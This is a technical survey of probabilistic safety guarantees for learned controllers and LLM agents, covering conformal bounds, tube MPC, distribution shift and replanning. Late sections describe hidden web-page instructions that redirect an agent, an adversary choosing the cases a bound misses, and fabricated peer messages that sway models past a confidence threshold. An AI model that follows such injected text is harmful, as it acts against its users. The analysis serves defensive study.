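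Designers can also choose plans that survive as many surprises as possible. *Optimally Resilient Strategies in Pushdown Safety Games* (2019) describes a method by Dallal, Neider and Tabuada that computes such strategies for systems with finitely many states. *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (2017) extends the method to other kinds of goals and finds that the resulting strategies are typically no larger than ordinary ones. In the migration, a state with two verified copies in separate accounts survives one unexpected deletion, as long as no single faulty command can reach both accounts. Counting the deletions a state can survive gives a safety margin without a measure of distance between states.

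## Can the error bound be measured instead of assumed?

Every guarantee so far depends on an error bound W, or a list of possible outcomes F, that somebody has supplied. A designer can get either from knowledge of the system, from an assumption that the system behaves smoothly, or from a record of the model's past errors.

| Source of the bound | What it needs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering knowledge | Specifications, contracts, physical limits | Nothing outside the engineer's list can happen |
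| Smoothness, for example with a Gaussian process | Measurements of the system | Similar states and actions have similar results |
| Conformal prediction | Held-out predictions and the actual results | The next error resembles a random draw from the recorded ones |

Engineering knowledge gives the strongest bound when available. A manufacturer's tolerance for a valve or a provider's contractual maximum price holds at every step, however long the plan is, and requires no data. Its weakness is that it can leave something out, such as the $180 transfer fee missing from the agent's cost model. No manufacturer publishes a tolerance for a neural network's predictions, so learned models usually need one of the other two sources.

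### Bounds from smoothness

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives a predicted result and a standard deviation for any state and action. The standard deviation is small near past measurements and grows with distance from them. A setting called the length scale, l, determines how quickly it grows. In the simplest case, with one exact measurement at distance d, the standard deviation is

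σ₀ √(1 − exp(−d²/l²)),

where σ₀ is its value before any measurement. This comes to about 10% of σ₀ at a tenth of a length scale from the measurement, and about 80% at a full length scale. If the true length scale is only a tenth of the assumed one, the model reports 10% where it should report 80%, and a bound based on it is eight times too narrow. Software usually estimates l from the data, but it can't detect an abrupt change that the data missed.

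Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, uses these models to keep a controller safe while it learns. Before each action, the method calculates an ellipsoid of likely states for each of the next N steps, on the assumption that a trusted backup controller takes over after the action. The learning controller may act only if every ellipsoid lies within the limits and the last one lies inside an invariant set. The safety theorem assumes that:

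- the true dynamics don't change too sharply from one state to the next;
- the model's error stays within some multiple of its reported variance, with probability at least 1 − δ;
- a normal distribution describes the predicted states well enough.

The designer also has to supply the backup controller and its invariant set.

In ten simulated tasks, the measured probability of staying safe at the end of training averaged 100% over five runs. Violations did occur early in training, when the second assumption was false because the model had too little data for its uncertainty estimates to be reliable. In the most complex task, a hopping robot with 11 state variables, the backup controller overrode every action, so the robot stayed upright but never used what it had learned.

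Smoothness is a reasonable assumption for a robot arm but a poor one for shell commands, since `>>` and `>` look almost alike and have very different effects.

### Bounds from past errors

Conformal prediction doesn't assume smoothness. It is a statistical method that turns a predictor's past errors into a bound that holds with a chosen probability. The usual version is split conformal prediction. For the cost of copying a batch of records in the database migration, it works as follows:

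1. Take a trained model and set aside n transitions that played no part in its training. Here these are 99 past transfers.
2. Give each transition a *score* that measures how wrong the prediction was. Here the score is the gap in dollars between the predicted and the actual cost.
3. Choose a failure probability α, such as 5%, and calculate k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here k is 95.
4. Sort the scores and use the k-th smallest as the bound, q. If the 95th smallest error is $3, then q is $3.

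The score of the next transfer is then at most q with probability at least 1 − α. *Chance-constrained neural MPC under uncontrollable agents via sequential convex programming* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) states this result on the single condition that the old scores and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. The result holds for any distribution of errors and even for a poor model, although a poor model makes q large.

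The 95% is an average over both possible calibration sets and situations. If the scores are independent, one set of 99 transfers may give a bound that holds 93% of the time and another a bound that holds 97% of the time. The average over situations is more dangerous. If one step in twenty is a deletion, a bound that fails at every deletion but holds at all other steps is still right 95% of the time. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman et al., 2026) addresses this problem in the tool calls of LLM agents, where errors in a rare but dangerous field, such as the recipient of an email, can go unnoticed among many harmless ones. It sets a separate threshold and risk budget for each kind of field.

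### The price of a long plan

If k is larger than n, the record has no k-th smallest score, so the method sets q to infinity and the bound rules nothing out. A finite bound with a failure probability of 5% therefore requires at least 19 transitions, and a smaller failure probability requires more.

For a plan of T steps, designers usually divide the total failure probability δ equally, allowing α = δ/T per step. The chance that the bound fails at least once is then at most δ, whether or not failures at different steps are related. The error bound q is finite only if the number of calibration transitions n is at least T/δ − 1. For example, a total of 5% over 100 steps allows 0.05% per step and requires at least 100/0.05 − 1 = 1,999 transitions.

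| Steps in the plan | Total failure probability 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 399 | 1,999 | 19,999 |
| 100 | 1,999 | 9,999 | 99,999 |
| 1,000 | 19,999 | 99,999 | 999,999 |

If the designer knew that failures at different steps were independent, the 1,999 would fall only to 1,950.

These figures are minimums. With 1,999 transitions, q is the largest error in the record, so one odd transition determines it. The bound also widens as the allowed failure probability per step shrinks. For normally distributed errors, lowering that probability from 5% to 0.05% widens the bound from 1.96 to 3.48 standard deviations. The increase can be much larger for an LLM agent. If a transfer tool falsely reports success once in a thousand uses, a bound that may fail at 5% of steps can leave out all of those false reports, but one that may fail at 0.05% has to include at least half of them.

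Wang and colleagues guarantee that their simulated car keeps clear of pedestrians with a chosen probability at each step, but not over the whole drive. This weaker guarantee means they don't have to divide the failure probability among the steps.

Another option is to give each complete task one score. *CoFineLLM* (2025), which concerns robots that follow instructions in ordinary language, uses the planner's worst error over all the steps of a mission. A 5% failure probability for a whole mission then requires data from only 19 missions, but if each has 100 steps, that is 1,900 steps, so the saving is small. The main advantage is that the steps of one mission may depend on each other in any way, as long as the missions are exchangeable. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) does the same for tool-using agents, treating everything from the retrieved documents to the final answer as one unit.

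### A measured tube for a learned model

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) combines conformal prediction with tube MPC and, of the existing methods, comes closest to a full transfer of tubes to a learned world model. The planner receives only camera images, not positions and velocities. An encoder network compresses each image into a few numbers. These numbers and their change since the previous image form the *latent state* s, which has 10 entries in the simplest task and 24 in the other two. A second network, f, predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. Because latent states are lists of numbers, the planner can subtract one from another, as a tube requires.

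The disturbance is e = s⁺ − f(s, u), where s⁺ is the latent state that the encoder computes from the next image. Its score is

r = eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e,

where the matrix Σ describes how large the errors usually are in each direction. The score is thus a squared distance, measured in units of the typical error. Nath and colleagues compute q from recorded transitions, with a failure probability of δ/T per step. All errors with a score of at most q form an ellipsoid, and this ellipsoid serves as W.

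The safety limits need translating too, because nobody can write "keep the gripper below 9 cm" as a formula in latent numbers. The researchers generate images of safe and unsafe situations, label them using the simulator's measurements, and train a classifier that gives safer latent states a higher score. They then apply conformal prediction to held-out unsafe images to choose a threshold η that a new unsafe image's score would rarely reach.

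The planner chooses a nominal plan and a feedback rule together. At each step, the nominal plan's classifier score must exceed η by at least the total amount that all earlier errors could have lowered it. This is constraint tightening applied to a classifier score instead of a position. The whole tube must also stay inside an ellipsoid that contains about 90% of the recorded latent states, because errors elsewhere may differ from the recorded ones.

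Under Theorem 1, the latent state and the action stay in their tubes for all T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. It has three premises:

- At each step, the score of the actual error is exchangeable with the recorded scores.
- The error ellipsoid at the actual state fits inside the one that the planner used, which it computed at the planned state.
- The feedback rule keeps the state in the tube for every error in those ellipsoids, when a linear approximation around the plan replaces f.

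The proof is short. By the first premise, each error lies in its ellipsoid with probability at least 1 − δ/T, so all T errors lie in their ellipsoids with probability at least 1 − δ. If they all do, then by the other two premises every error is inside the set that the tube was built for, and the ordinary tube argument applies.

### Results on three robot tasks

Nath and colleagues tested the method in simulation on 35 random start-goal pairs per task (apparently 36 for some baselines, judging by the percentages). In Reacher, a two-joint arm must avoid a range of angles at its second joint. In Cube, an arm must carry a cube without raising its gripper above 9 cm. In Rope, two arms must move a rope over a bump without touching the bump. Each cell below gives the share of trials that stayed safe, followed by the share that stayed safe and reached the goal.

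| Method | Reacher | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% / 100% | 94% / 94% | 100% / 89% |
| Same planner without tubes | 100% / 97% | 31% / 28% | 69% / 61% |
| Without tubes or the limit to familiar states | 100% / 97% | 25% / 22% | 78% / 69% |
| Learned safety filter | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 37% / 37% |
| Penalty for straying from known safe states | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 57% / 57% |
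| Planner without constraints | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 54% / 54% |

The Cube and Rope results are good evidence for the tubes, because the planner in the second row had the same world model, classifier and threshold. The tubes also added little time, raising a planning step in Rope from 0.60 to 0.65 seconds. Reacher is less informative, since the planner without tubes never broke the limit either. Without tubes, restricting the planner to familiar states made two more Cube trials safe but three more Rope trials unsafe, so the effect of that restriction alone is unclear. Even a perfect record in 35 trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of about 8%.

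The formal guarantee is weaker than these results. The researchers set the failure probability to 10% for Reacher and Cube and 40% for Rope, with plans of five steps in Reacher and ten in the other two tasks. If those probabilities apply to a whole plan, as δ does in the theorem, the Rope tube is only guaranteed to hold for all ten steps with a probability of at least 60%. The 40,000 scores for Rope would have given a finite bound even at a total failure probability of 0.025%, so a shortage of data can't explain the choice of 40%. A lower failure probability probably made the error bound too large to leave enough room for a plan.

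The theorem also covers only one plan, but the controller makes a new one at every step. The failure probabilities of ten consecutive ten-step plans, at 10% each, could add up to 100%, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a 100-step task. The planner also uses no terminal set, so it may find no valid plan at the next step.

Several other gaps remain between the theorem and a safe robot:

- The exchangeability premise is hard to defend, because the controller's own choices determine which errors it meets. The researchers support it by recording varied starts and goals and by keeping the tube among familiar states, but they don't prove it.
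- They describe the calibration transitions as held out, yet took them from the same expert runs that they used for training. If the model trained on neighbouring images, its recorded errors will be smaller than its errors in a new run.
- The third premise ignores the error of the linear approximation. Leeman and colleagues' method for nonlinear systems has an explicit term for it, μτ².
- Staying in the tube is safe only if the classifier is right about the states in it, and the classifier has a failure probability of its own.

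The researchers also ran two real robot arms with a rope, but they used only the basic planner, without constraints or tubes. All their evidence about safety therefore comes from simulation.

### Proofs that take the bound as given

In *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees*, Nuchkrua and Boonto (2026) study a controller whose latent model keeps learning while it operates. By assuming the error bound, they get a stronger theorem than *Pixels to Proofs*, which does not prove recursive feasibility. They prove it by the familiar method of shifting the old plan and appending a fallback action. They write that their safety guarantees need only a bounded one-step prediction error, but they also assume the terminal set. Their tests use a simulated system with two state variables.

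Nuchkrua and Boonto's model outputs an uncertainty σ for each prediction, and they tighten each limit by at least Lσ, where L is the fastest rate at which the constraint can change with the state. The strength of the guarantee depends on how σ compares with the real errors. For normally distributed errors in one dimension, a margin of one standard deviation fails 16% of the time when the plan runs along the tightened limit.

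Replacing the assumed bound with a measured one would not be enough to complete the proof. Recursive feasibility concerns every later step, and the proof no longer holds after the first error outside the bound. If each step has an independent 1% chance of such an error, the chance of avoiding one is 37% over 100 steps and 0.004% over 1,000 steps.

For a job with no fixed end, a designer could allow a smaller chance of failure at each step, so that the total never exceeds 5%. Goodall suggests an allowance that shrinks with the square of the step number. A Gaussian process can supply a bound for any probability, however small, because its formula assumes how the errors are distributed, including the rare ones. Conformal prediction needs a record large enough to contain those rare errors. Under Goodall's schedule, it would need almost 2 million transitions by step 100, and any finite record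 would eventually be too small.

### What a tool-using agent would need

To apply Nath and colleagues' robot arm method to an LLM agent, a designer needs a way to score prediction errors, transitions that represent the agent's real work, and a definition of what is unsafe.

For money, the score can be in dollars. For the state of the two database copies, the model could list the possible results of a command from most to least likely, and the score could be the actual result's position on that list. If q is 3, the first three entries contain the next result with the chosen probability, and they can serve as F(x, u). A result missing from the list gets an infinite score. If that happens too often, q is infinite, and no list the model produces is long enough to reach the chosen probability.

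Some models already do part of this. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes a model that, in a customer-service simulation, considers several possible user replies but predicts only one. The model also learned to predict meaning instead of exact wording, and it leaves out objects' identification numbers. Scoring the meaning of its predictions would be fairer than scoring their wording, but could overlook a missing number that an agent needs before deleting "copy 2".

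*Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures the error in the predicted advantage of one course of action over another, instead of the error in the predicted state. The paper proves that an arbitrarily small prediction error can reverse the ranking of two actions of nearly equal value, and that a model can be completely wrong about the next state and still value every plan correctly. The agent replaces its original action with a suggested one only if the predicted advantage exceeds a conformal bound on the error in that advantage plus an allowance for estimation noise.

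On three sets of tool-use problems, with a language model as the world model, this rule raised the average success rate of an agent running on Llama-3.1-8B from 63% to 92%. Accepting every suggestion lowered it to 51%. The measured error bound helped this tool-using agent, but it does not ensure that an action meets a safety constraint. The theory guarantees that an accepted action is better on average than the original one. The original action may itself break a limit, and an action that is better on average can still carry a small chance of losing the database.

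The promised limit on harmful replacements is also a share of all requests. If the limit is 5% and the agent accepts one suggestion in ten, up to half of the accepted suggestions could make things worse.

Representative transitions may be the hardest requirement. A twenty-step migration with a total failure probability of 1% needs at least 1,999 of them, or about 100 complete migrations, and most companies carry out very few. Test copies of the servers could supply the rest, if dropped connections and interfering jobs are as common there as in real use. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) explain a further difficulty with text in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*. Prompts can differ in so many ways that nobody can directly estimate how the recorded ones differ from the new ones, and correcting for the difference can leave a prediction set that contains every possible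 answer.

Even a representative record will often miss the worst cases. A false success report that occurs once in 10,000 uses has an 82% chance of being absent from 1,999 transitions. The bound would still be valid, because it allows failures in 0.05% of steps, which is five times that rate. But conformal prediction counts all failures equally, however serious, and one of these could be the loss of the only complete copy.

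The unsafe set is easy to write down for the migration: every state with less than one verified copy or more than $500 spent. For an agent with wider duties, people may have to label examples. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, take this route for agents that operate a phone, where the harmful steps include unwanted payments and disclosures of private messages. A network gives each proposed action a risk score between 0 and 1, and the system carries out the action only if the score is at most τ. To choose τ, the method takes n labelled actions and finds the largest value for which

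(H + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where H is the number of harmful actions among them that would have gone ahead. With 999 labelled actions and α = 1%, τ may let through at most nine harmful ones.

If new actions are exchangeable with the labelled ones, the system will on average carry out a harmful action at no more than 1% of steps. Over twenty steps this allows an average of 0.2 harmful actions, so as many as one migration in five could contain one. Feng and colleagues also judge each action by itself, without a tube or a terminal set. An action that is harmless in itself may still leave the agent no safe way to continue, for example by spending the money needed to cancel the new server.

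A designer could set a stricter limit for deletions alone, as Rahman and colleagues do for the most dangerous fields of a tool call, but each limit needs its own calibration data. By the formula above, a limit of 0.1% on harmful deletions would require at least 999 labelled examples of deletions.

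## Why can a measured bound fail once the agent acts on it?

When a planner uses a conformal bound, the bound affects which plan the agent follows, and so which states it visits and how others respond. The model's errors in those states may be larger than in the calibration data. Exchangeability can therefore fail because of the agent's own behaviour, as in *Pixels to Proofs*, even if nothing else has changed.

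### A bound that changes what it measures

Suppose the agent in the database migration plans with a margin of r dollars per batch. The smaller the margin, the more batches it sends at once, which disturbs the company's other jobs and makes transfer costs less predictable. Suppose that, as a result, the bound needed for 95% *coverage* (the share of cases in which the bound holds) is 6 − r/2 dollars.

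If the agent plans with a margin of $3, it needs $4.50. If it recalibrates and plans with $4.50, it needs only $3.75, and with $3.75 it needs about $4.13. As the agent keeps recalibrating, the margin approaches a fixed point of $4, where the margin it plans with equals the margin it needs. Along the way, every second margin is too small.

The procedure settles because a change in the margin changes the required bound by only half as much. If the required bound were 10 − 1.5r dollars, $4 would still be the fixed point, but recalibration would take the margin from $3 to $5.50, then $1.75, then $7.38, further from $4 each time.

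### Recalibrating until the margin settles

Two studies from November 2025 address this problem for vehicles and drones moving among other agents that react to them. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call the effect *endogenous distribution shift*. Their vehicle uses MPC and keeps a margin around the predicted positions of the other agents. After each round of driving, they calculate a new conformal margin from the recorded trajectories and move the current margin 80% or 90% of the way towards it. They stop when the margin barely changes between rounds.

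Their convergence theorem uses two constants. L_MPC limits how much a change in the margin can alter everyone's behaviour, and L_CP limits how much a change in behaviour can alter the calculated margin. If their product is less than 1, the rounds converge to a single fixed point, where the conformal guarantee holds.

They tested the method in simulation, allowing 15% of positions to fall outside the margin with two vehicles and 10% with three. Each cell lists, in order, the share of positions outside the margin, the collision rate, and the share of runs in which the vehicle reached its goal without a collision.

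| Method | Two vehicles | Three vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| No margin | – / 43% / 57% | – / 35% / 25% |
| One calibration | 0.3% / 0% / 91% | 40% / 2.3% / 89% |
| Repeated calibration | 12% / 0.5% / 97% | 11% / 1.0% / 88% |
| Repeated calibration and retraining | 4% / 1.5% / 97% | 7% / 0% / 97% |

A single calibration made the vehicle too cautious in one setting, where it sometimes got stuck, and too optimistic in the other. It is therefore hard to predict whether a calibration will err toward caution or optimism.

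The guarantee applies only after the margin has settled. With three vehicles and retraining, 71% of positions fell outside the margin in the first round and 27% in the second. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise states that, for iterative calibration in general, a proof of convergence doesn't establish coverage after each update. Without retraining, the three-vehicle margins began to change again when Binny and Dixit continued past the stopping point, which means the fixed point was unstable.

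### Limiting each change of plan

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, seek a guarantee for every round. They calculate the conformal radius q under the current plan, then add an allowance for how others may react to the next one:

new radius = q + β × (largest change in any action).

The constant β limits how far the others' paths can move for each unit of change in the agent's actions. It exists if everyone's motion responds smoothly. It grows with the length of the plan and can grow exponentially if the others' motion amplifies small differences.

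The next plan itself depends on the new radius, so the formula is circular. To solve it, they assume that a change in the radius changes the planner's actions by at most L_U times as much, and define κ = βL_U. If κ is less than 1 and q is no larger than the old radius r, the smallest radius that satisfies the resulting condition is

(q + κr)/(1 + κ).

In their drone simulation, r started at 8 metres, q was about 1.31 metres and κ was 0.6. The formula gives (1.31 + 4.8)/1.6, or about 3.82 metres. The drone therefore tries 3.82 metres and measures again before it reduces the radius further.

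By the theorem, with the chosen settings, there is a 95% probability that the calibration data will yield a radius that keeps the next plan safe at least 90% of the time. The designer must know the smoothness constants and a safe starting radius, and the planner must find a plan. Convergence requires κ below 1/3.

In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, recalibrating with the allowance kept coverage at its 90% target, and the radius settled near 0.78. Recalibrating without the allowance let coverage fall almost to zero in the early rounds. Two methods that kept their first bound used a radius of about 0.54, and their coverage also collapsed. This is good evidence for the allowance, at least where the assumptions hold.

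The drone test is weaker evidence of safety because all four methods avoided every collision, as the other drones had learned to keep clear. The κ of 0.6 was also too large for the convergence theorem to apply, although the radius did settle at about 1 metre. Each round used 200 runs of the same plan, and the car test needed 1,000. This isn't practical for tasks such as migrating a company's database, which can't be repeated 200 times before each adjustment to the margin.

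*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) applies a similar allowance to feedback controllers. It too treats a threshold measured under one policy as valid only for that policy.

An agent that chooses its actions at random can limit the change more directly. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a policy known to be safe and caps the ratio of the new policy's probability of each action to the safe policy's. Data from the safe policy determines the cap. If the safe policy deletes a file in 0.1% of cases and the cap is 5, the new policy may do so in at most 0.5%. An action that the safe policy never takes remains forbidden.

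This works because the agent can calculate how often each policy would choose an action, even though it doesn't know how the world will respond. The method assumes a stationary environment, so it covers changes in the agent's choices but not people who change their behaviour in response. In tests on designing biological sequences, a moderate limit sometimes improved results because the system wasted fewer trials on infeasible designs. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) addresses policies that keep learning from the data they generate.

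### When the reaction is too strong

The condition that the world must react less than proportionally is hard to avoid. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, define a sensitivity L such that changing the deployed predictor by a distance d changes the probability of any event by at most L × d. They prove that if L is 1 or more, no procedure with finite data can guarantee, in every such environment, both the promised coverage once the predictor has settled and prediction sets that ever exclude anything.

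The proof compares two environments that look almost the same. Suppose someone forecasts the share of people who will answer yes to a question and announces the forecast before they answer. In one environment the true share is always one percentage point above the forecast, up to 99%, and in the other it is one point below, down to 1%. After a forecast of 50%, the results are 51% and 49%, which take thousands of answers to tell apart. But if each new forecast is set to the last result, the forecasts eventually reach 99% in one environment and 1% in the other. For any amount of data, the difference between the two environments' responses to the same forecast can be made too small to detect.

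When L is below 1, a guarantee is possible, but the data required grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − L)², which is 4 at L = 0.5 and 100 at L = 0.9. These are worst-case results, so a particular environment with a high L may still be predictable.

### When the environment itself changes

Errors can also grow for reasons unrelated to the agent. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, consider changes that depend on an observable quantity, such as traffic density. They train a generative model to produce typical prediction errors for each value of that quantity. While driving, the vehicle measures the current value, generates synthetic errors for that value and calculates a conformal bound from them. It then adds a margin for the difference between synthetic and real errors.

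They simulated a two-lane road under ten sets of conditions and trained the generator on five of them. Both versions with the extra margin kept the vehicle almost perfectly safe and met the 90% coverage target in all ten. When the vehicle followed its first plan without correction, violations were frequent with a fixed calibration set, and some also occurred with synthetic data without the margin. Planning alone took 42 milliseconds per step, and generating 500 to 1,000 errors brought the total to just under half a second at most.

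The guarantee requires a limit on how far the synthetic error distribution is from the real one. Rahaman and colleagues say this limit can't be known without prior knowledge, and they estimate it from a few real trajectories or from similar conditions. Four of the five unseen conditions lay between ones the generator had trained on, so the test provides little evidence about unfamiliar traffic. They leave how other road users react to the vehicle for future work.

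For language models, Lin and colleagues give more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. They tested 16 models on 272 pairs of subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on the other. For every model, standard conformal prediction's coverage fell well below its 90% target on some pairs. Reweighting raised every model's median coverage but made the answer sets somewhat larger. It requires a batch of the new questions, though not their answers, and works best if similar questions produce similar errors.

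### Which repair fits which failure

| Failure | Example in the migration | Repair | What the repair needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift that the agent can track | Transfer prices rise a little each day | Continuous recalibration | Prompt feedback and affordable misses |
| A shift of limited size | Larger batches slow the company's other jobs | A wider margin or a smaller change of plan | A credible limit on the shift |
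| An outcome absent from the data | A full disk makes the tool report a false success for the first time | None based on the data alone | Knowledge of the system, or a limit on what the agent can do |

*Performative Risk Control* (2025) describes a method by Gibbs and Candès that handles drift by continually re-estimating a single parameter. In a simple version for transfer costs, the agent raises its bound by 95 cents after each miss (a cost above the bound) and lowers it by 5 cents after each hit. The bound stays level in the long run only if about one transfer in 20 is a miss. So as long as the errors stay within some range, long-run coverage is 95%, however prices move.

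This guarantee covers only the average over time, so it permits many misses in a row. The agent also has to miss before it can adjust. That is acceptable if a miss makes a transfer cost a dollar too much, but the guarantee is useless if a miss deletes the last copy of the database.

No calculation can recover an outcome that the data doesn't contain. Suppose two companies have identical records of 1,999 transfers, none of them with a full disk. When a disk is full, one company's tool reports it correctly and the other's reports success. Any method that uses only the records gives both companies the same bound, which is wrong for one of them. Reweighting doesn't help, because the records contain no example of a full disk to reweight. A generator that learned from the records has no basis for producing the missing outcome either.

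A limit on the size of a shift can bound the loss of coverage even when the shift brings new outcomes. If no event's probability changes by more than one percentage point, 95% coverage can fall no lower than 94%, whatever the new events are. But this counts the lost database as one of the permitted failures, and somebody still has to justify the one-point limit.

### The same question under social pressure

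A language model's errors can change even when its task stays the same. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) first had four open models answer multiple-choice questions alone. They used the results to set a probability threshold so that the options above it would include the correct answer 90% of the time. The models then saw each question again with six invented messages, supposedly from other models, that all gave the same wrong answer.

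Coverage fell from 90% to 74%, but it rose when the messages disagreed with one another or were all correct. Hu and Su call the effect a *score-mechanism shift* because the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer changes even though the question stays the same.

They also tested a decision rule from earlier research on debates between models. The system acts alone if only one answer is above the threshold and otherwise asks a person. They averaged the four models' probabilities and looked at the questions where the messages had changed the top answer from right to wrong. On 12% of these, the system acted alone on the wrong answer. For Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model tested separately, the figure was 71%. Averaging didn't cancel the errors because all four models had read the same messages.

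These percentages apply only to questions on which the answer flipped, a median of 64 per test split for the combined system. The models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the exact rates may not carry over to newer ones. Still, the result shows that a threshold measured on a model working alone can fail when the model works with others. High confidence did not prevent this, since Qwen2.5-32B was the most confident model before the messages appeared.

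Hu and Su explain why the usual repairs fail:

- Reweighting the questions changes nothing, because the questions are identical and every weight is 1.
- Treating the messages as part of the input requires knowing how likely each set of messages is, but an opponent can change them after the designer has estimated this.
- Separate thresholds for each model still left three of the four below target, at 61%, 72% and 74%.
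- Calibrating on answers given under pressure restored 90% coverage, but the system then acted alone on only 3.6% of questions, compared with 45% before. It also requires knowing in advance what the pressure will look like.

### An opponent who moves last

Instructions hidden in a web page create a similar problem for an LLM agent. The agent's model predicts that the agent will get some information from the page and then continue its task. If the agent follows the hidden instructions instead, the next state differs from the prediction, so the page has caused a disturbance. An opponent chose this disturbance, possibly after the designer measured and set the bound.

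A conformal guarantee assumes that the next case is a random draw, so it can fail when an opponent chooses the case after the bound is set. An opponent who can find or create the 5% of cases that a 95% bound misses can make the bound fail every time. Recalibrating after an attack covers that attack, but the opponent can then choose another.

Tube MPC doesn't have this weakness if W is correct, because its proof allows for an adversary. For a web page, however, W would have to cover the effect of any text anyone might write. Without a proven limit on how text can influence the model, the designer has to assume the agent might take any action its permissions allow.

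### Why a good average can hide the worst failures

Average coverage is a poor way to detect a targeted attack. In one of Hu and Su's tests, an opponent without access to the correct answers chose 10% of the questions. Coverage on those questions fell from 92% to 52%, but overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%. An attack on a tenth of the questions cannot lower the average by more than ten percentage points.

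Hu and Su cite a proof by Barber and colleagues that no method can exactly guarantee the promised coverage in every individual situation without assumptions about the distribution. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) provides a guarantee that still averages over situations. However, it holds with high probability for the calibration data actually collected, at every point as the data accumulates, and not just on average over possible calibration sets.

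Monitoring can be slow to detect a failure that affects only rare actions. Suppose one step in 1,000 is a deletion, and coverage on deletions falls from 95% to zero while all other steps stay at 95%. The overall average falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If misses are independent, it takes about 210,000 steps for that drop to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for telling a real change from chance. By then the agent will have carried out about 210 deletions, and the bound will have failed on all of them.

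## Does replanning after every observation make up for a wrong model?

An agent without a trustworthy error bound can still observe the result of each action and replan. This works well for many physical systems, even if the designer didn't allow for disturbances. It works less well when a single action can do lasting damage or when the agent misreads the results.

### Why ordinary MPC tolerates small errors

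As in tube MPC, feedback keeps errors from adding up, even if the controller is designed without considering disturbances. Rawlings and colleagues give the example of the system x⁺ = x + u + w, where the disturbance w can be anything between −1 and 1.

An MPC controller that plans three steps ahead on this system always subtracts 8/13 of the current state, which gives x⁺ = (5/13)x + w. Wherever the state starts, it ends up within about 1.63 of zero and stays there. If the size of w never exceeds 0.1, that distance shrinks to about 0.16, even though the controller doesn't use the size of w.

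More generally, Proposition 3.5 in the textbook shows that ordinary MPC brings the state into a neighbourhood of its target and keeps it there if the disturbances are small enough and the optimal cost is a continuous function of the state.

The optimal cost is the total cost of the best plan from the current state, and without disturbances it falls at every step. A disturbance can raise it by changing the next state, but only slightly if the disturbance is small and the cost is continuous. In the example, the optimal cost at x = 10 is about 81. The next step would lower it to 12 without a disturbance, or to 19 with the worst one. At x = 1 the cost is about 0.8, and the worst disturbance raises it to 1.5. The state therefore approaches the target until the disturbances are as strong as the correction.

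Ordinary MPC has this robustness without modification, but the robustness doesn't ensure that the state stays within a given limit. In the example, disturbances of up to 1 could push the state past a limit of 1.5. Rawlings and colleagues say a related theorem proves that some permitted disturbance size exists but doesn't give its value. A designer again needs W to know whether the neighbourhood lies inside the limits.

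### When one action changes everything

The continuity condition matters even for simple systems. Rawlings and colleagues describe Teel's example of a system with two state variables, x₁ and x₂, and a controller that plans two steps ahead and must end with both at zero. If x₁ is exactly zero, the controller chooses u = 0 and reaches the target in one step. Otherwise it chooses u = 1, which sets x₁ to zero and x₂ to the length of the previous state vector, and it reaches the target in the next step. Without disturbances, this works from every starting point.

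Suppose a disturbance adds a small amount to both variables at every step. Since x₁ is never exactly zero, the controller chooses u = 1 every time, and x₂ grows without limit. This happens no matter how small the disturbance is, even though the controller replans at every step.

An agent migrating a database could get stuck in the same way if it restarted the copy whenever the two databases differed. If customers place an order every hour and a copy takes two hours, the databases will still differ when each copy finishes, so the agent will keep starting new ones. It could avoid this by accepting a small difference and then copying only the new orders.

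Such tolerance does not help with the last copy. Once that copy is gone, no plan can meet the company's constraint, so the optimal cost jumps from perhaps $20 to infinity. This case fails the proposition's conditions because the disturbance was not small, the cost is not continuous, and no later plan can reduce it. Spending comes much closer to meeting them, because a batch that costs $3 too much changes the remaining budget by only $3.

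### What language agents gain from replanning

Most LLM agents already replan in a basic way, including those built on ReAct, a common design in which the language model reasons before each action. When these agents fail, it is despite seeing the result of every step.

*TAPE* (Jeong, Kim and Lee, 2026) uses a more elaborate loop, in which a language model writes several plans and the system combines them into a graph by merging states that match in their main facts. The model predicts the cost of each action and the value of each end state. A conventional solver then picks the best path within the budget, and the system forces the language model to output exactly the action on that path. If the result differs from the expected state, the system builds and solves a new graph.

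On four sets of tasks with added limits, such as budgets, this raised success rates in the hard settings by an average of 21.0 percentage points over existing designs. One of the four was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push can make it unsolvable. With GPT-4.1-mini, the full system solved 46% of the puzzles, compared with 5% for ReAct. Jeong and colleagues also removed parts of the system to measure what each contributed:

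| Other parts in use | Without replanning | With replanning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 37% |
| Solver | 30% | 36% |
| Forced actions | 19% | 42% |
| Solver and forced actions | 38% | 46% |

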